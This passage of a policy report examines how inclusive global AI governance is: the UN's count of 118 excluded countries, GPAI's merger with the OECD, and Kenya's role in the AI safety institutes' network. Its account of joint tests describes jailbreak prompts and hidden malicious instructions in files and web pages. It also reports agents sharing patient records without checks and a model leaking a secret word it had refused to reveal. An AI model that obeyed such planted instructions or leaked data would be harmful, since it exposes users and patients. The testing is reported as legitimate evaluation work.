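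Without this group, the number of countries party to none of the initiatives would rise from 118 to 134, including an increase from one to 11 in Eastern Europe and from none to four in the Western group. Europe would still be far better represented than Africa, but its near-complete representation depends on a single initiative hosted by a European organisation. Malaysia and Thailand got no credit in the count for the ASEAN guide to AI governance, which they helped to write.

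The Advisory Body's sample of seven initiatives is also small. *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023), by the digital rights group Global Partners Digital, counted more than 50 active international initiatives, nearly a quarter of them within the UN system. Its list includes a BRICS study group and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which are not in the Advisory Body's sample. A broader sample would probably have reduced the count of 118 countries left out. But Global Partners Digital reached a similar conclusion by a different method, finding that organisations and governments in Europe and the United States led most of the important initiatives.

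The Advisory Body's sample excluded the UN's own texts, including UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. The Assembly adopted the first resolution unanimously, so adding it to the sample would have made nearly every country party to at least one text.

The Advisory Body disclosed this exclusion in a footnote, and it is reasonable for measuring membership of groups outside the UN. But the Advisory Body also recommended several new UN bodies, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a fund for AI, and leaving out the UN's existing work helped make the case for them. The figure is best read as a measure of who belonged to selective groups. It does not mean that 118 governments had no part in any international agreement on AI.

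### Signatures and authorship

The count gives signing a set of principles the same weight as helping to draft them. Egypt gets one point for the OECD principles, which it accepted after they were finished. The United States also gets one point for them, although it had delegates in the expert group that prepared them. South Africa had no delegate in that group either, and gets one point for the G20 principles, which came from the OECD text.

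So 118 is probably too low as a count of the countries without a say in the texts. Adding Egypt alone would make it 119. The full number is hard to calculate, because governments rarely publish who proposed which words, and some signatories of the Bletchley Declaration may have influenced its wording. Still, the number is very unlikely to be below 118, because a country outside all seven initiatives had no formal part in writing any of them.

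The count also gives every country equal weight, regardless of population. The 75 countries that were party to at least one initiative include China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, and together the 75 have most of the world's population. The other 118 make up about 61% of countries but have a much smaller share of the world's people. They include Pakistan, Bangladesh and Ethiopia, but also many small island states.

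The best evidence about influence comes from another part of the United Nations report, on the topics on the agenda. The Advisory Body found that major initiatives had paid relatively little attention to several subjects that matter to particular regions, such as the governance of training data, access to computing power, help with building expertise, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in armed conflict. It took this as a sign of underrepresentation.

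The Advisory Body supported the point with a survey of more than 340 people, in which respondents from the Western group perceived the risks of AI differently from those elsewhere. The respondents were individuals rather than governments, so their answers cannot establish what the 118 governments would have asked for. But unlike a count of signatures, the survey does make it more plausible that different participants would have chosen different priorities.

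### The case for starting small

The Advisory Body called the selectivity of small groups "understandable at an early stage of governance", when governments are still experimenting, competing over norms and getting used to a new technology. But it argued that broad representation becomes more important as governance matures, for both fairness and effectiveness.

The fairness argument is that people should have a meaningful role in decisions about a technology that affects them, especially people from previously excluded communities. The argument applies to all 118 countries, whether or not they have an AI industry.

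The effectiveness argument is that small groups can defeat their own aims, because governments need the countries outside the group to cooperate if they want compatible rules, safe systems everywhere and a shared understanding of the science. The Advisory Body gave the example of "red lines", or outright prohibitions, which it thought governments could enforce only if every country accepted them. It also noted, as a complication, that a given AI system becomes cheaper over time while the most advanced systems become more expensive.

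That complication makes the effectiveness argument stronger for some purposes than others. Only a few countries can build the most advanced systems, so a small group that includes those countries could do useful work on testing them. But many more countries can soon afford a system that was advanced two years ago. Rules on how people use AI therefore need wide support fairly quickly, even if rules on how companies develop it can start with fewer governments.

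Countries that were not involved at the start can still adhere to the OECD principles, support the Hiroshima process or join the Council of Europe's convention, so defenders of the selective forums can reply that most of them are open. The Advisory Body considered this reply, again in a footnote, and doubted that openness would provide representation and legitimacy "at the speed and breadth required". It thought AI was spreading too fast and that a few countries and companies would still make the decisions.

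The point about decisions is hard to dispute, because a country that joins later accepts a text others wrote. Readers can check the doubts about speed and breadth against later membership lists.

### Recounting with the Hiroshima supporters

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group is a good test because it asks little of its supporters and has attracted many developing countries. The Advisory Body did not count supporters as parties. *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, records that Australia joined on the group's first day, May 2, 2024. Australia was also party to the other six initiatives, so it would have been counted as party to all seven if support for the Hiroshima process had qualified.

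The table below removes a country from the 118 once it supports the Hiroshima process. It combines the October 2025 membership list from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications with the joining dates in the ministry's *News & Updates*.

| Date | Supporters among the 118 that had joined since the previous date | Countries remaining |
|---|---|---|
| September 19, 2024 (the UN report's release) | Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Thailand | 114 |
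| December 2, 2024 | Viet Nam | 113 |
| October 29, 2025 | Malaysia | 112 |
| Spring 2026 | Kazakhstan and perhaps three others | 108 to 111 |

By this measure, the figure was already four too high when the report came out. The last row is a range because the group had 66 supporters in March 2026, and some of the newest cannot be identified. Safin confirms that Kazakhstan is a supporter, and up to three more supporters could come from the 118.

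The Friends Group grew quickly, but mostly by adding countries that the UN had not counted as left out. Of the 20 G77 countries known to support it, 14 were already party to at least one of the seven initiatives. The other six are all in Southeast Asia. By October 2025, their support had reduced the number of Asia-Pacific countries party to no initiative from 44 to 38. The number was still 48 in Africa and 25 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria had also become supporters by then, but they had not been among the 118.

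These results mostly support the Advisory Body's doubts. Between seven and ten countries left the group of 118 in almost two years. At that pace, the rest would take roughly another two to three decades to leave. This projection is crude, because a single diplomatic campaign could bring in a dozen African governments at once, as Japan's efforts did on a smaller scale in Southeast Asia. But it suggests that an open invitation is not enough without active recruitment.

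The recount also applies a looser test than the UN's. The Japanese ministry describes Friends Group members as supporting "the spirit" of the Hiroshima process, which is weaker than endorsing the G7 ministers' statement. On a strict reading of the Advisory Body's rule, joining the group would not have removed any of these countries from the 118.

They also had no say in the code of conduct, which the G7 finished before any of them joined, but several have since taken part in the group's practical work.

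A newer sample of initiatives would lower the number further. Bangladesh and Guatemala, both among the 118, endorsed the declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026, according to The Tribune's *Global support swells for New Delhi AI Declaration*. Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, also among the 118, were founding signatories of the Chinese-backed AI cooperation organisation in July 2026, according to AsiaOne.

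### Later uses of the figure

The Advisory Body expected its analysis to be out of date "within months" and described the seven initiatives it examined as a sample. Other writers often left out one or both qualifications.

IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, a summary by a sustainable development research group, simplified the count almost immediately. It draws on a UN press release and describes the 118 countries as "missing altogether". That is accurate for the seven initiatives, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the countries are missing from AI governance as a whole.

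A year later the UN was still using the figure to describe the current situation. In September 2025, before a General Assembly meeting on the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue on AI, Lennon wrote in *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance* that the 118 countries were not party to "any of the significant" international initiatives of recent years. Lennon dated the report correctly but did not mention that it had examined only seven initiatives, or that several of the 118 had since become supporters of one of them.

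The same UN News article overstated the meeting's novelty when it called it the first time that all 193 member states would have a say in how international AI governance develops. All of them had been able to take part when the General Assembly adopted its two resolutions on AI in 2024, though the new bodies may give them a more regular role. Like the original count, the article's claim leaves out the UN's own texts.

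Natorski's paper *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also goes beyond what the count can support. It discusses the UN report and then says that only a few states "actively and continuously participate" in the most important international work on AI. This may well be true, but the Advisory Body counted endorsements, and a government can sign a declaration without attending another meeting. Evidence of continuous participation would have to come from attendance lists, working groups and drafting records, which the seven-initiative count did not use.

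## The merger of GPAI with the OECD's AI work, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi under India's chairmanship and announced that GPAI would merge with the OECD's work on AI. In the same declaration, GPAI (2024) repeated a promise to pursue a diverse membership, "with a particular focus on low and middle-income countries". By September 2026 the merged partnership had admitted two countries, Malta and Saudi Arabia, both high-income.

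### Why GPAI gave up its independence

The immediate cause of the merger was that the OECD's agreement with Canada and France to host GPAI's secretariat was due to expire at the end of 2023. GPAI's members failed to negotiate a new agreement that year, so they extended the old one by six months and asked a working group, initially of 18 members, to find a permanent solution. The concept note that set the terms of the merger (GPAI, 2024) describes the group's two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The members chose the joint body in March 2024, three months after their ministers had promised to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity".

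In *A new institution for governing AI?* (Brookings, 2024), Andrew Wyckoff, former head of the OECD's science and technology directorate, traced GPAI's troubles to its original design. Canada and France had wanted an independent institution that they would lead, and their centres in Montreal and Paris organised all the substantive work. The other members saw the two founders as in control and felt little ownership of the partnership.

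The centres also made GPAI hard to fund, because governments find it almost impossible to give money to another government's research centre. GPAI's reliance on voluntary contributions made its income unstable, which led to frequent staff changes. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

GPAI's experts and governments also disagreed about its purpose. The experts expected to recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries wanted them to build practical tools for policies that governments would make elsewhere, including at the OECD. Wyckoff judged that the experts became frustrated and produced little of use. Meanwhile, the OECD's own network of experts helped produce a definition of AI, a way of classifying AI systems and a project to track AI incidents.

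Wyckoff's career gives him a reason to favour the OECD, but the failed talks about the secretariat support what he wrote about money. He wrote less about what the merger meant for poorer members. For Senegal, it moved the organisation of GPAI's work from centres in G7 countries to the staff of the OECD, which Senegal does not belong to. In return, the concept note lowered the annual contribution towards the secretariat from €54,000 to €20,000 for members outside the OECD.

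### What "equal footing" covers

The merged GPAI began with 44 member countries: the 38 members of the OECD plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Twenty-two OECD countries were already in GPAI, so the merger added 16. Thirteen are European, and the other three (Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica) are in the G77.

The members promised the six countries outside the OECD an "equal footing", meaning that GPAI would treat all members alike in every aspect of its operation, including the work programme and the admission of members and observers. The OECD was also arranging for citizens of all member countries to compete for jobs in the secretariat. Late in the drafting, one government asked for clearer wording on equal footing and on oversight of the budget.

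Equal footing matters most in the Plenary, which approves reports, the work programme and new members by consensus, so Senegal can block a report that the United States wants to publish under the GPAI name. Ministers meet in the Council, normally once a year, to give general direction and endorse the Plenary's decisions.

The Steering Group cannot make decisions, but it comments on outlines of reports before the Plenary sees them. For the rest of 2024, its government members were 15 countries and the European Union. Of these countries, only India and Serbia were outside the OECD, and only India and Colombia were in the G77. Business groups, trade unions and civil society organisations also have places on the Steering Group and can propose projects, but governments applying to join GPAI have no place on it.

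Countries outside the OECD have had more success in obtaining the chair. India shared the post with Slovakia in 2024, Serbia shared it with Slovakia in 2025, and Singapore and South Korea chaired the Council meeting in February 2026. But the chair normally pays for the Council meeting, which could discourage poorer members from volunteering.

### Who can change the principles

GPAI members are equal only inside the partnership, which works under the OECD's rules of procedure and financial regulations. All GPAI members approve the partnership's budget, but it then becomes part of the overall OECD budget, which the OECD's own members adopt.

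The same limit applies to the AI principles that GPAI is based on. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee proposes changes and the OECD Council adopts them, as happened in November 2023 and again in May 2024, two months before the merger. According to the OECD, the 2024 revision dealt with misinformation, called for ways to override or shut down AI systems that risk causing harm, and added a reference to environmental sustainability.

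India can therefore argue through GPAI for changes to the principles but cannot vote on them, while Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico can vote as OECD members. Wyckoff expects GPAI's work to feed directly into OECD recommendations. Some countries outside the OECD may also take part in the committee's discussions. The next formal review is due by May 2029. Brazil or India would probably need an OECD member's support to add more on local languages or access to computing power to the principles.

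GPAI's consensus rule can also keep something out of a text. In New Delhi in July 2024, the old GPAI's ministers reaffirmed their commitment to both the OECD Recommendation and UNESCO's. When the Council of the larger, merged GPAI met in Belgrade that December, a participant suggested mentioning the UNESCO text in the new declaration. The chair left it out because the members were "not fully aligned", according to GPAI's meeting record (2025). It is not public who objected, so the resistance may not have come from a rich country.

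Thirty-six of the 44 member countries took part in that meeting, including six of the eight in the G77. The other two, Chile and Costa Rica, are not on the list of delegations. Senegal joined online, as did Ireland, South Korea, Singapore and Türkiye.

### How a country joins

The OECD sets out the procedure for new members:

1. A government sends the secretariat an expression of interest, which it can do at any time.
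2. After a preliminary check, it may receive an invitation to complete an application form.
3. It shows that it adheres to the OECD Recommendation, that it has actively promoted responsible AI "grounded in human rights" at home and abroad, and that it can nominate experts who know enough to inform GPAI's work.
4. It commits to paying €20,000 a year.
5. The existing members receive the form as submitted and decide by consensus.
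6. The country and the OECD exchange letters to complete the process.

In the meantime, the members may invite applicants to meetings, and the Plenary can admit other countries as observers by consensus. The Council can also invite ministers from selected countries to discuss a particular subject.

Romania attended a GPAI ministerial meeting in Paris in February 2025 as one of 20 states that France had invited. It was not a GPAI member and had no vote, but its minister Bogdan Ivan said, "We are at the table where decisions are made," according to Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*. Ivan also called joining the OECD Romania's next objective and the GPAI meeting a step towards it, which suggests that some governments value GPAI partly as a route into the OECD.

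### Which condition stops poorer countries

Adhering to the OECD Recommendation is probably the easiest condition to meet. The text is non-binding, and Egypt and Peru had accepted it without joining GPAI. Members also need some common starting point, but the present conditions do not offer newcomers the alternative that some existing members had. India, Senegal and Serbia were not adherents in December 2023, and the old GPAI had let them endorse its own copy of the principles instead.

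A record of promoting responsible AI takes longer to build. Requiring one makes sense as a way to keep out governments that only want the prestige of membership. But the record has to include international work, and the 118 countries in the UN's count have the least of it to report, partly because earlier groups did not include them.

The members seem to have applied the human rights part of this condition generously. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy and scores very low on both political indexes on the old GPAI's shortlist. But it could cite practical work. The OECD's *More partnerships, more insights, better tools* (2024) describes a project with the Saudi data and AI authority to record AI incidents in Arabic. The same authority led the country's entry into GPAI, according to Digital Watch's *Saudi Arabia steps into global AI leadership to shape AI future*. After admitting Saudi Arabia,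 the members would find it hard to refuse Rwanda or Morocco on human rights grounds.

The expert requirement is the one most likely to stop a low-income country from applying. GPAI produces research, and a member that cannot contribute depends on the others. A government needs only a few qualified people, though, and Senegal joined in 2022, when expertise also counted. But a small country's few specialists are probably already busy writing its AI strategy, teaching and attending UN meetings.

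GPAI can get around this problem because its secretariat can invite experts directly to improve regional balance. A Kenyan researcher could take part even though Kenya is not a member. GPAI could use the same power to admit a government first and help it find experts afterwards.

The dues are a smaller obstacle, and GPAI could afford to waive them. OECD countries fund the secretariat through the OECD's core budget, so only eight members owe the separate fee, a total of €160,000 a year. That is a small fraction of the $5 million that Wyckoff considers the minimum for a new international body. Exempting ten low-income countries would cost €200,000 in lost income. A fee gives a government some reason to use its membership, but travel and staff time probably cost more than the fee. GPAI reduces travel costs by letting people attend the Plenary remotely.

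A country can meet every condition for joining GPAI and still be refused, because any existing member can veto its application. Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024) pointed this out when ministers announced the merger. Consensus ensures that every member is willing to work with the newcomer, but it becomes harder to reach as GPAI grows, and the next applicant needs 46 countries and the European Union not to object.

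### Who has joined since the merger

On February 9, 2025, soon after GPAI's members had approved the application process, seven countries expressed interest in joining: Cambodia, Croatia, Kazakhstan, Malta, Morocco, Romania and Rwanda. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025) presents this as progress on enlarging GPAI. Three of these countries are in the G77, but a year later only Malta of the seven had joined. Saudi Arabia, which was not in the group, joined at about the same time. In September 2026 the OECD still gave the total as 46 countries and listed no later entries.

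It is unclear whether the other six countries completed an application or whether a member objected. Romania belongs to the European Union and had adhered to the OECD principles by 2023, so its absence suggests that lack of money is not the only obstacle.

Some of these governments can also join other organisations. Cambodia became a founding member of the Chinese-backed World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2026, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Joins New World AI Alliance* (2026). Ten African countries signed the organisation's founding agreement, by AsiaOne's count, while GPAI has admitted one African country, Senegal, in six years.

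The table below counts GPAI's Global South members by both tests. It leaves out the European Union, treats Serbia and Türkiye as European and uses current income groups throughout.

| Date | Member countries | In the G77 | Global South by the income test |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 14 | 2 (14%) | 2 (14%) |
| November 2022 | 28 | 5 (18%) | 5 (18%) |
| July 2024 | 44 | 8 (18%) | 6 (14%) |
| February 2026 | 46 | 9 (20%) | 6 (13%) |

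The G77 share of GPAI's membership has grown, but four of the nine G77 members (Chile, Costa Rica, Saudi Arabia and Singapore) are high-income. Six GPAI members count as developing by income: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, India, Mexico and Senegal. By that measure, the Global South's share is slightly smaller than when GPAI began, although GPAI now has more than three times as many member countries. The merger caused most of the drop since 2022, because only one of the 16 countries it added, Colombia, counts as developing.

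### Morocco and the newer adherents

The OECD principles have also gained few supporters outside the organisation. The OECD named eight non-member adherents in December 2023, and in May 2024 the OECD (2024) gave a total of 47 adherents, including the European Union. The other 46 match the 38 OECD members plus those eight countries. Saudi Arabia adhered later, and Alriyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* describes it as one of ten adherents from outside the OECD. Saudi Arabia was the only new one if the ten include the EU; otherwise, one other country had also joined.

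Morocco did not join GPAI, although ITU gives its "decision to join" as an example of new membership. ITU's source is The North Africa Post's *Morocco to join Global Partnership on AI* (2025). Despite its headline, the article reports only that Morocco was one of the seven countries that expressed interest. Morocco is not on the OECD's 2026 list of members.

There is little evidence that Morocco adhered to the principles instead. It was not an adherent in December 2023, and the count of ten leaves room for at most one country besides Saudi Arabia.

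### The promise to recruit developing countries

OECD officials presented the merger as good for poorer countries. Audrey Plonk, a deputy director at the OECD, told Science|Business that the new structure would be accessible to the developing world and that "Africa is a focus". The OECD followed up with some outreach, including two workshops with the African Union in 2024, in Paris and Cairo. Two years after Plonk spoke, Senegal was still the only African member.

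The members' statements about recruitment have become less specific. In July 2024 they promised to focus on low- and middle-income countries. In the Belgrade declaration that December, they looked forward to new members "including developing and emerging economies" (GPAI, 2024). When the Council met in New Delhi in February 2026, the co-chairs' summary called for expansion "on the basis of shared values" and a diversity of national and regional perspectives, but did not mention developing countries as a group to recruit (GPAI, 2026).

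The co-chairs, ministers from Singapore and South Korea, described the entry of Malta and Saudi Arabia as a sign of momentum. That is generous, since these were the only two additions in 19 months and neither is a low- or middle-income country. The old GPAI had added 14 members in less than two and a half years.

Ministers also seem to have missed a chance to renew the promise together. Slovakia planned a summit in Bratislava for November 2025, with a declaration for ministers to adopt and discussions on sharing the benefits of AI with developing countries, according to the Council of the European Union's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025). But the OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists no declaration from 2025.

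Wyckoff offers the best defence of slow growth. He considered the merged GPAI diverse enough to answer complaints about inclusion and small enough to get things done, and argued that a body can become more inclusive over time. The old GPAI's growth gives that argument some support, but the merged GPAI has not yet continued that growth. With one African country among its 46 members, it is still open to complaints about inclusion.

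Developing countries can do some work with GPAI without joining. The co-chairs said that members were developing an AI policy toolkit with countries and regions outside the partnership. A small ministry may find this work more useful than attending two Plenary meetings a year, because it can concentrate on guidance it expects to use. But only GPAI's members vote on which projects to pursue and whether to approve the results.

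## The institutes' network after its founding, 2025 and 2026

The ten members that founded the Network in San Francisco in November 2024 were still its only members two years later, but its name, leadership and stated purpose had all changed. The members had also published reports on three joint tests of AI models. These reports are the best evidence of what Kenya has done as a member.

### From safety to measurement

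In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, instructed the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. CAISI stayed in the Network, but its stated reasons for belonging changed. In 2024 Lutnick's predecessor spoke of coordinating with allies. CAISI now takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), and it will continue to argue for American interests there.

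A government with those aims has some reason to want more developing countries in the Network, because several developing countries also work with China on AI. So far the change in policy has not brought in any new developing countries.

CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The members confirmed the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became the network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, and Britain's is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

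In 2024 the founders promised to engage partners in all regions of the world. The network admitted no new members in its first year, and British officials did not repeat the promise when they announced its new name. Adam Beaumont, UK AISI's interim director, did say that testing has to be global because companies develop and deploy AI systems globally.

### The first guidance

In February 2026 the members published eight points they had agreed on in San Diego. Most concern good scientific practice, such as setting clear objectives and reporting methods so that others can repeat a test. One is that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions the members had not settled, including what evaluators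 with limited money and staff should test first.

The members completed their first full guidance around the time of their meeting in Seoul in July 2026. They wrote it for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test AI systems. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it has four parts:

- choosing objectives and suitable benchmarks (standard sets of test questions)
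- making results comparable
- drawing out a model's real abilities
- running tests, keeping logs and finding errors

UK AISI's outline of the four parts does not mention languages, although the members had agreed in February that they were important. The guidance builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, and NIST had noted that the agreement in San Diego reflected many of CAISI's efforts. Other members could ask for changes, but those with no draft of their own were probably responding to American ideas.

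Three members published papers on the open questions. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of only the models inside them, and Canada wrote about which results evaluators should share or withhold. France advised evaluators with limited resources to start with quick, light tests and to ask what decision each result would change. UK AISI lists no paper by Kenya, though Kenya probably knows more than France about evaluating AI with very little equipment.

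### Members and everyone else

The official lists from December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 name the same ten members. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) still counted ten in November 2026. The Global South therefore still has two members, Kenya and Singapore, or only Kenya by the income test.

The Network does not appear to have an observer or associate status. IAPS proposed both before the first meeting, but official accounts of the Network mention only members and the people they invite. Companies and technical organisations attended the San Diego meeting, and companies and civil society groups attended the one in Seoul. Neither meeting's account mentions a government from outside the Network, though neither lists everyone who came. Scientists from non-member governments took part in San Francisco, so these governments may have less access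 now than at the start.

The members also planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026. India had announced its own AI safety institute but was not a member of the Network.

### Three joint tests

The Network published its joint tests over nine months, to coincide with meetings in San Francisco, Paris and Vancouver.

| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
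| Lead institutes | Singapore, UK, US | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Subjects | Maths, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests, hacking | Fraud and data leaks, hacking |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Anonymous |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Kenya's recorded part | None | Kiswahili grading and analysis | New fraud tasks, Kiswahili work, analysis of hacking tests |

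The first was a trial run in which the three lead institutes gave the same school maths problems to the same model and got scores that differed by more than five percentage points. They compared their code and found that Singapore's low score of 89.9% came from differences in how the software read the answers and limited their length. The corrected scores ranged from 94.8% to 96.4%. On a reading test, where the institutes gave the model different instructions, the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7.

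The American institute ran the part of the network's pilot test that covered 14 languages. The model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the institute had supplied worked examples only in English, and the network's members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

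Native speakers had a much larger role in the second test. Singapore gave two models prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, along with "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Another AI model graded the answers, and then people at each institute checked the grades in the languages they knew. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that on average 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English.

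One of the clearest problems was in Kiswahili. The two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, and at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaks. The models had the same weakness in Japanese and Korean, so it was not limited to languages with little training data.

Britain led a separate strand on hacking. International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) describes about 130,000 runs on a French set of questions and 800 on another benchmark, with Japan and South Korea providing translations.

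The third test covered AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Each agent received 156 tasks per language. Some were openly criminal, some hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page, and others were innocent but easy to handle carelessly. To pass, an agent had to refuse the criminal tasks, ignore the hidden instructions and complete the innocent tasks safely. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other. Some failures were technical, because translation errors had broken the tools, so these figures understate how often the agents would have behaved safely with working tools.

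In Kiswahili the rates were 50.6% and 19.9%. The weaker agent refused none of the 29 malicious requests for sensitive information. The stronger one did better but still agreed to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had consented.

These numbers are rough, because most came from a single run and a gap of two percentage points in the third test amounts to about three tasks. They are also of little use for judging current AI, because every model the Network named dates from 2024. Adan and colleagues had found no later joint test by October 2026.

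### What Kenya did with its seat

Kenya's role grew in the second test, in which its staff graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. They found answers that mixed Kiswahili with English or repeated the question, and one model that produced a refusal to reveal a secret word, followed by the word itself.

For the third test, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and built the tools for them. The other seven sets of tasks came from existing public benchmarks. The institutes translated all the tasks, so the agents attempted Kenya's in languages such as French and Korean as well as Kiswahili. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, Kenya also helped analyse the agents' attempts at hacking.

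But there is no record that Kenya ran a model in any of the tests. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and wrote the grading instructions. The following table uses Adan and colleagues' count of what each member did.

| Member | Tests led | Tests in which it ran models | Tests in which it led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
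| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| European Union | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

How much influence the Global South has had on these tests depends largely on whether Singapore counts as part of it. Singapore and Kenya are the network's two G77 members, and Singapore has helped lead every test. If the Global South is defined by income instead, Kenya is its only member in the network, and Kenya has never led a test or, on the public record, run a model.

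Adan and colleagues call Kenya's position in the third test "extractive collaboration", meaning that Kenya contributed work while others controlled the equipment and the overall design. The label seems too harsh, because Kenya chose the subject of its tasks and its staff are credited co-authors of both reports. Canada had a similar role in the tests, and nobody would describe Canada as a source of cheap labour. Adan and colleagues themselves say that the documents cannot show whether either country chose its role or had no alternative. They also warn that the reports may leave out some of the smaller members' work.

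Their main point is still persuasive. Four institutes that did not lead the third test designed new parts of it, and Kenya was the only one of the four with no record of running a model. They recommend that each participant lead at least one part of a joint test and get direct access to the models. Kenya could reasonably have led the work on fraud in Kiswahili, including the scoring.

### The institute behind the seat

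Kenya had no AI safety institute when it joined, but both later reports credit a body called Kenya AISI. According to Adan and colleagues, it has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented computing power of its own. Both reports name the same four Kenyan contributors. It is unclear how many others work there.

Kenya's four authors on the third report were not an unusually small group. Adan and colleagues estimate that the EU's AI Office also had four and Japan had three. Kenya's shortage of computing power is therefore easier to document than a shortage of people, at least for projects of this size.

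Access to models was probably not the main obstacle in the second test. Anyone can download Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and the institutes put the prompts and scoring measures in a public software repository. Kenya could in principle repeat the test without asking a company or another government, if it had enough computing power. Some African teams do similar work cheaply. Researchers at two South African universities, for instance, used university computers and paid cloud services to test how well models detect sentiment in five local languages.

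Access matters much more for the most advanced systems, whose developers do not offer them for download. The institutes that test these systems before release rely on voluntary agreements with the developers, and there is no record of such an agreement with Kenya.

Kenya has also started to supervise AI in use. Orembo mentions a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme for overseeing new AI applications, at the country's Communications Authority. If the Authority and Kenya AISI work together, the sandbox could give the institute evidence about real products, which most of the Network's joint tests have lacked.

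Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said his team contributed to the Network by explaining what safety, security and inclusivity mean in a Kenyan context. In an interview with Rutkowska for Apolitical, a platform for government officials, he said that inclusivity was the big gap in discussions of AI safety. He thought it was difficult to raise in meetings because it led to arguments about geopolitics and which countries should have access to the technology.

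### Criticism from a member

Thigo, whose own government belonged to the group he was criticising, went further in February 2026. At the launch of a research network for developing countries, he said that the Global South had "always been excluded" from the conversation about AI safety and that such a model was "not acceptable", according to Digital Watch's transcript.

Thigo called the problem structural and named four gaps. Developing countries have too few people trained in red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They also lack computing power, and existing tests do not fit their languages and cultures. The fourth gap is control of benchmarks, which Thigo argued are not neutral because the institutions that write them decide which harms to measure and what counts as safe.

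The joint tests partly support his fourth point. Kenya could add a harm it cared about, but Singapore's instructions determined how people graded the results. Thigo also wants safety to include misinformation and damage to water supplies and the environment, but the Network has been narrowing its focus since 2024, and a group of testing institutes is poorly placed to deal with all of those harms.

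At a roundtable on the same day, Thigo acknowledged that most African governments lack technical staff as well as AI policies. A seat in the Network would not fix this by itself. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) also reports that, according to Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy specialist at the UN, searches for "Africa" in AI incident databases return results about African Americans. Without better records of AI incidents in their countries, African governments will find it hard to persuade anyone to test for the problems that occur there.

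Orembo, the Kenyan researcher who distinguishes "model risks" from "deployment risks", objects to both the network's membership and what the institutes test. She thinks they concentrate on dangerous capabilities and miss the harms that arise in use. She adds that safety rules often assume that courts, regulators and journalists will act when a company discloses a problem, but disclosure achieves very little where they cannot.

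The Network's joint tests only partly fit this description. They covered ordinary harms such as fraud, privacy violations and leaks of personal data, and Kenya's section of the third report deals with health records and phishing. But the agents worked with simulated tools, and a few detected this. None of the tests covered the credit-scoring or welfare systems that worry Orembo, and no laboratory test could show whether someone who is refused a benefit can appeal.

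In the second test, Canada found that a prompt about copyright in T. S. Eliot's work did not test misuse there, because the copyright had already expired in Canada. An answer that was unacceptable in one country could therefore be harmless in another.

### Risks that cross borders

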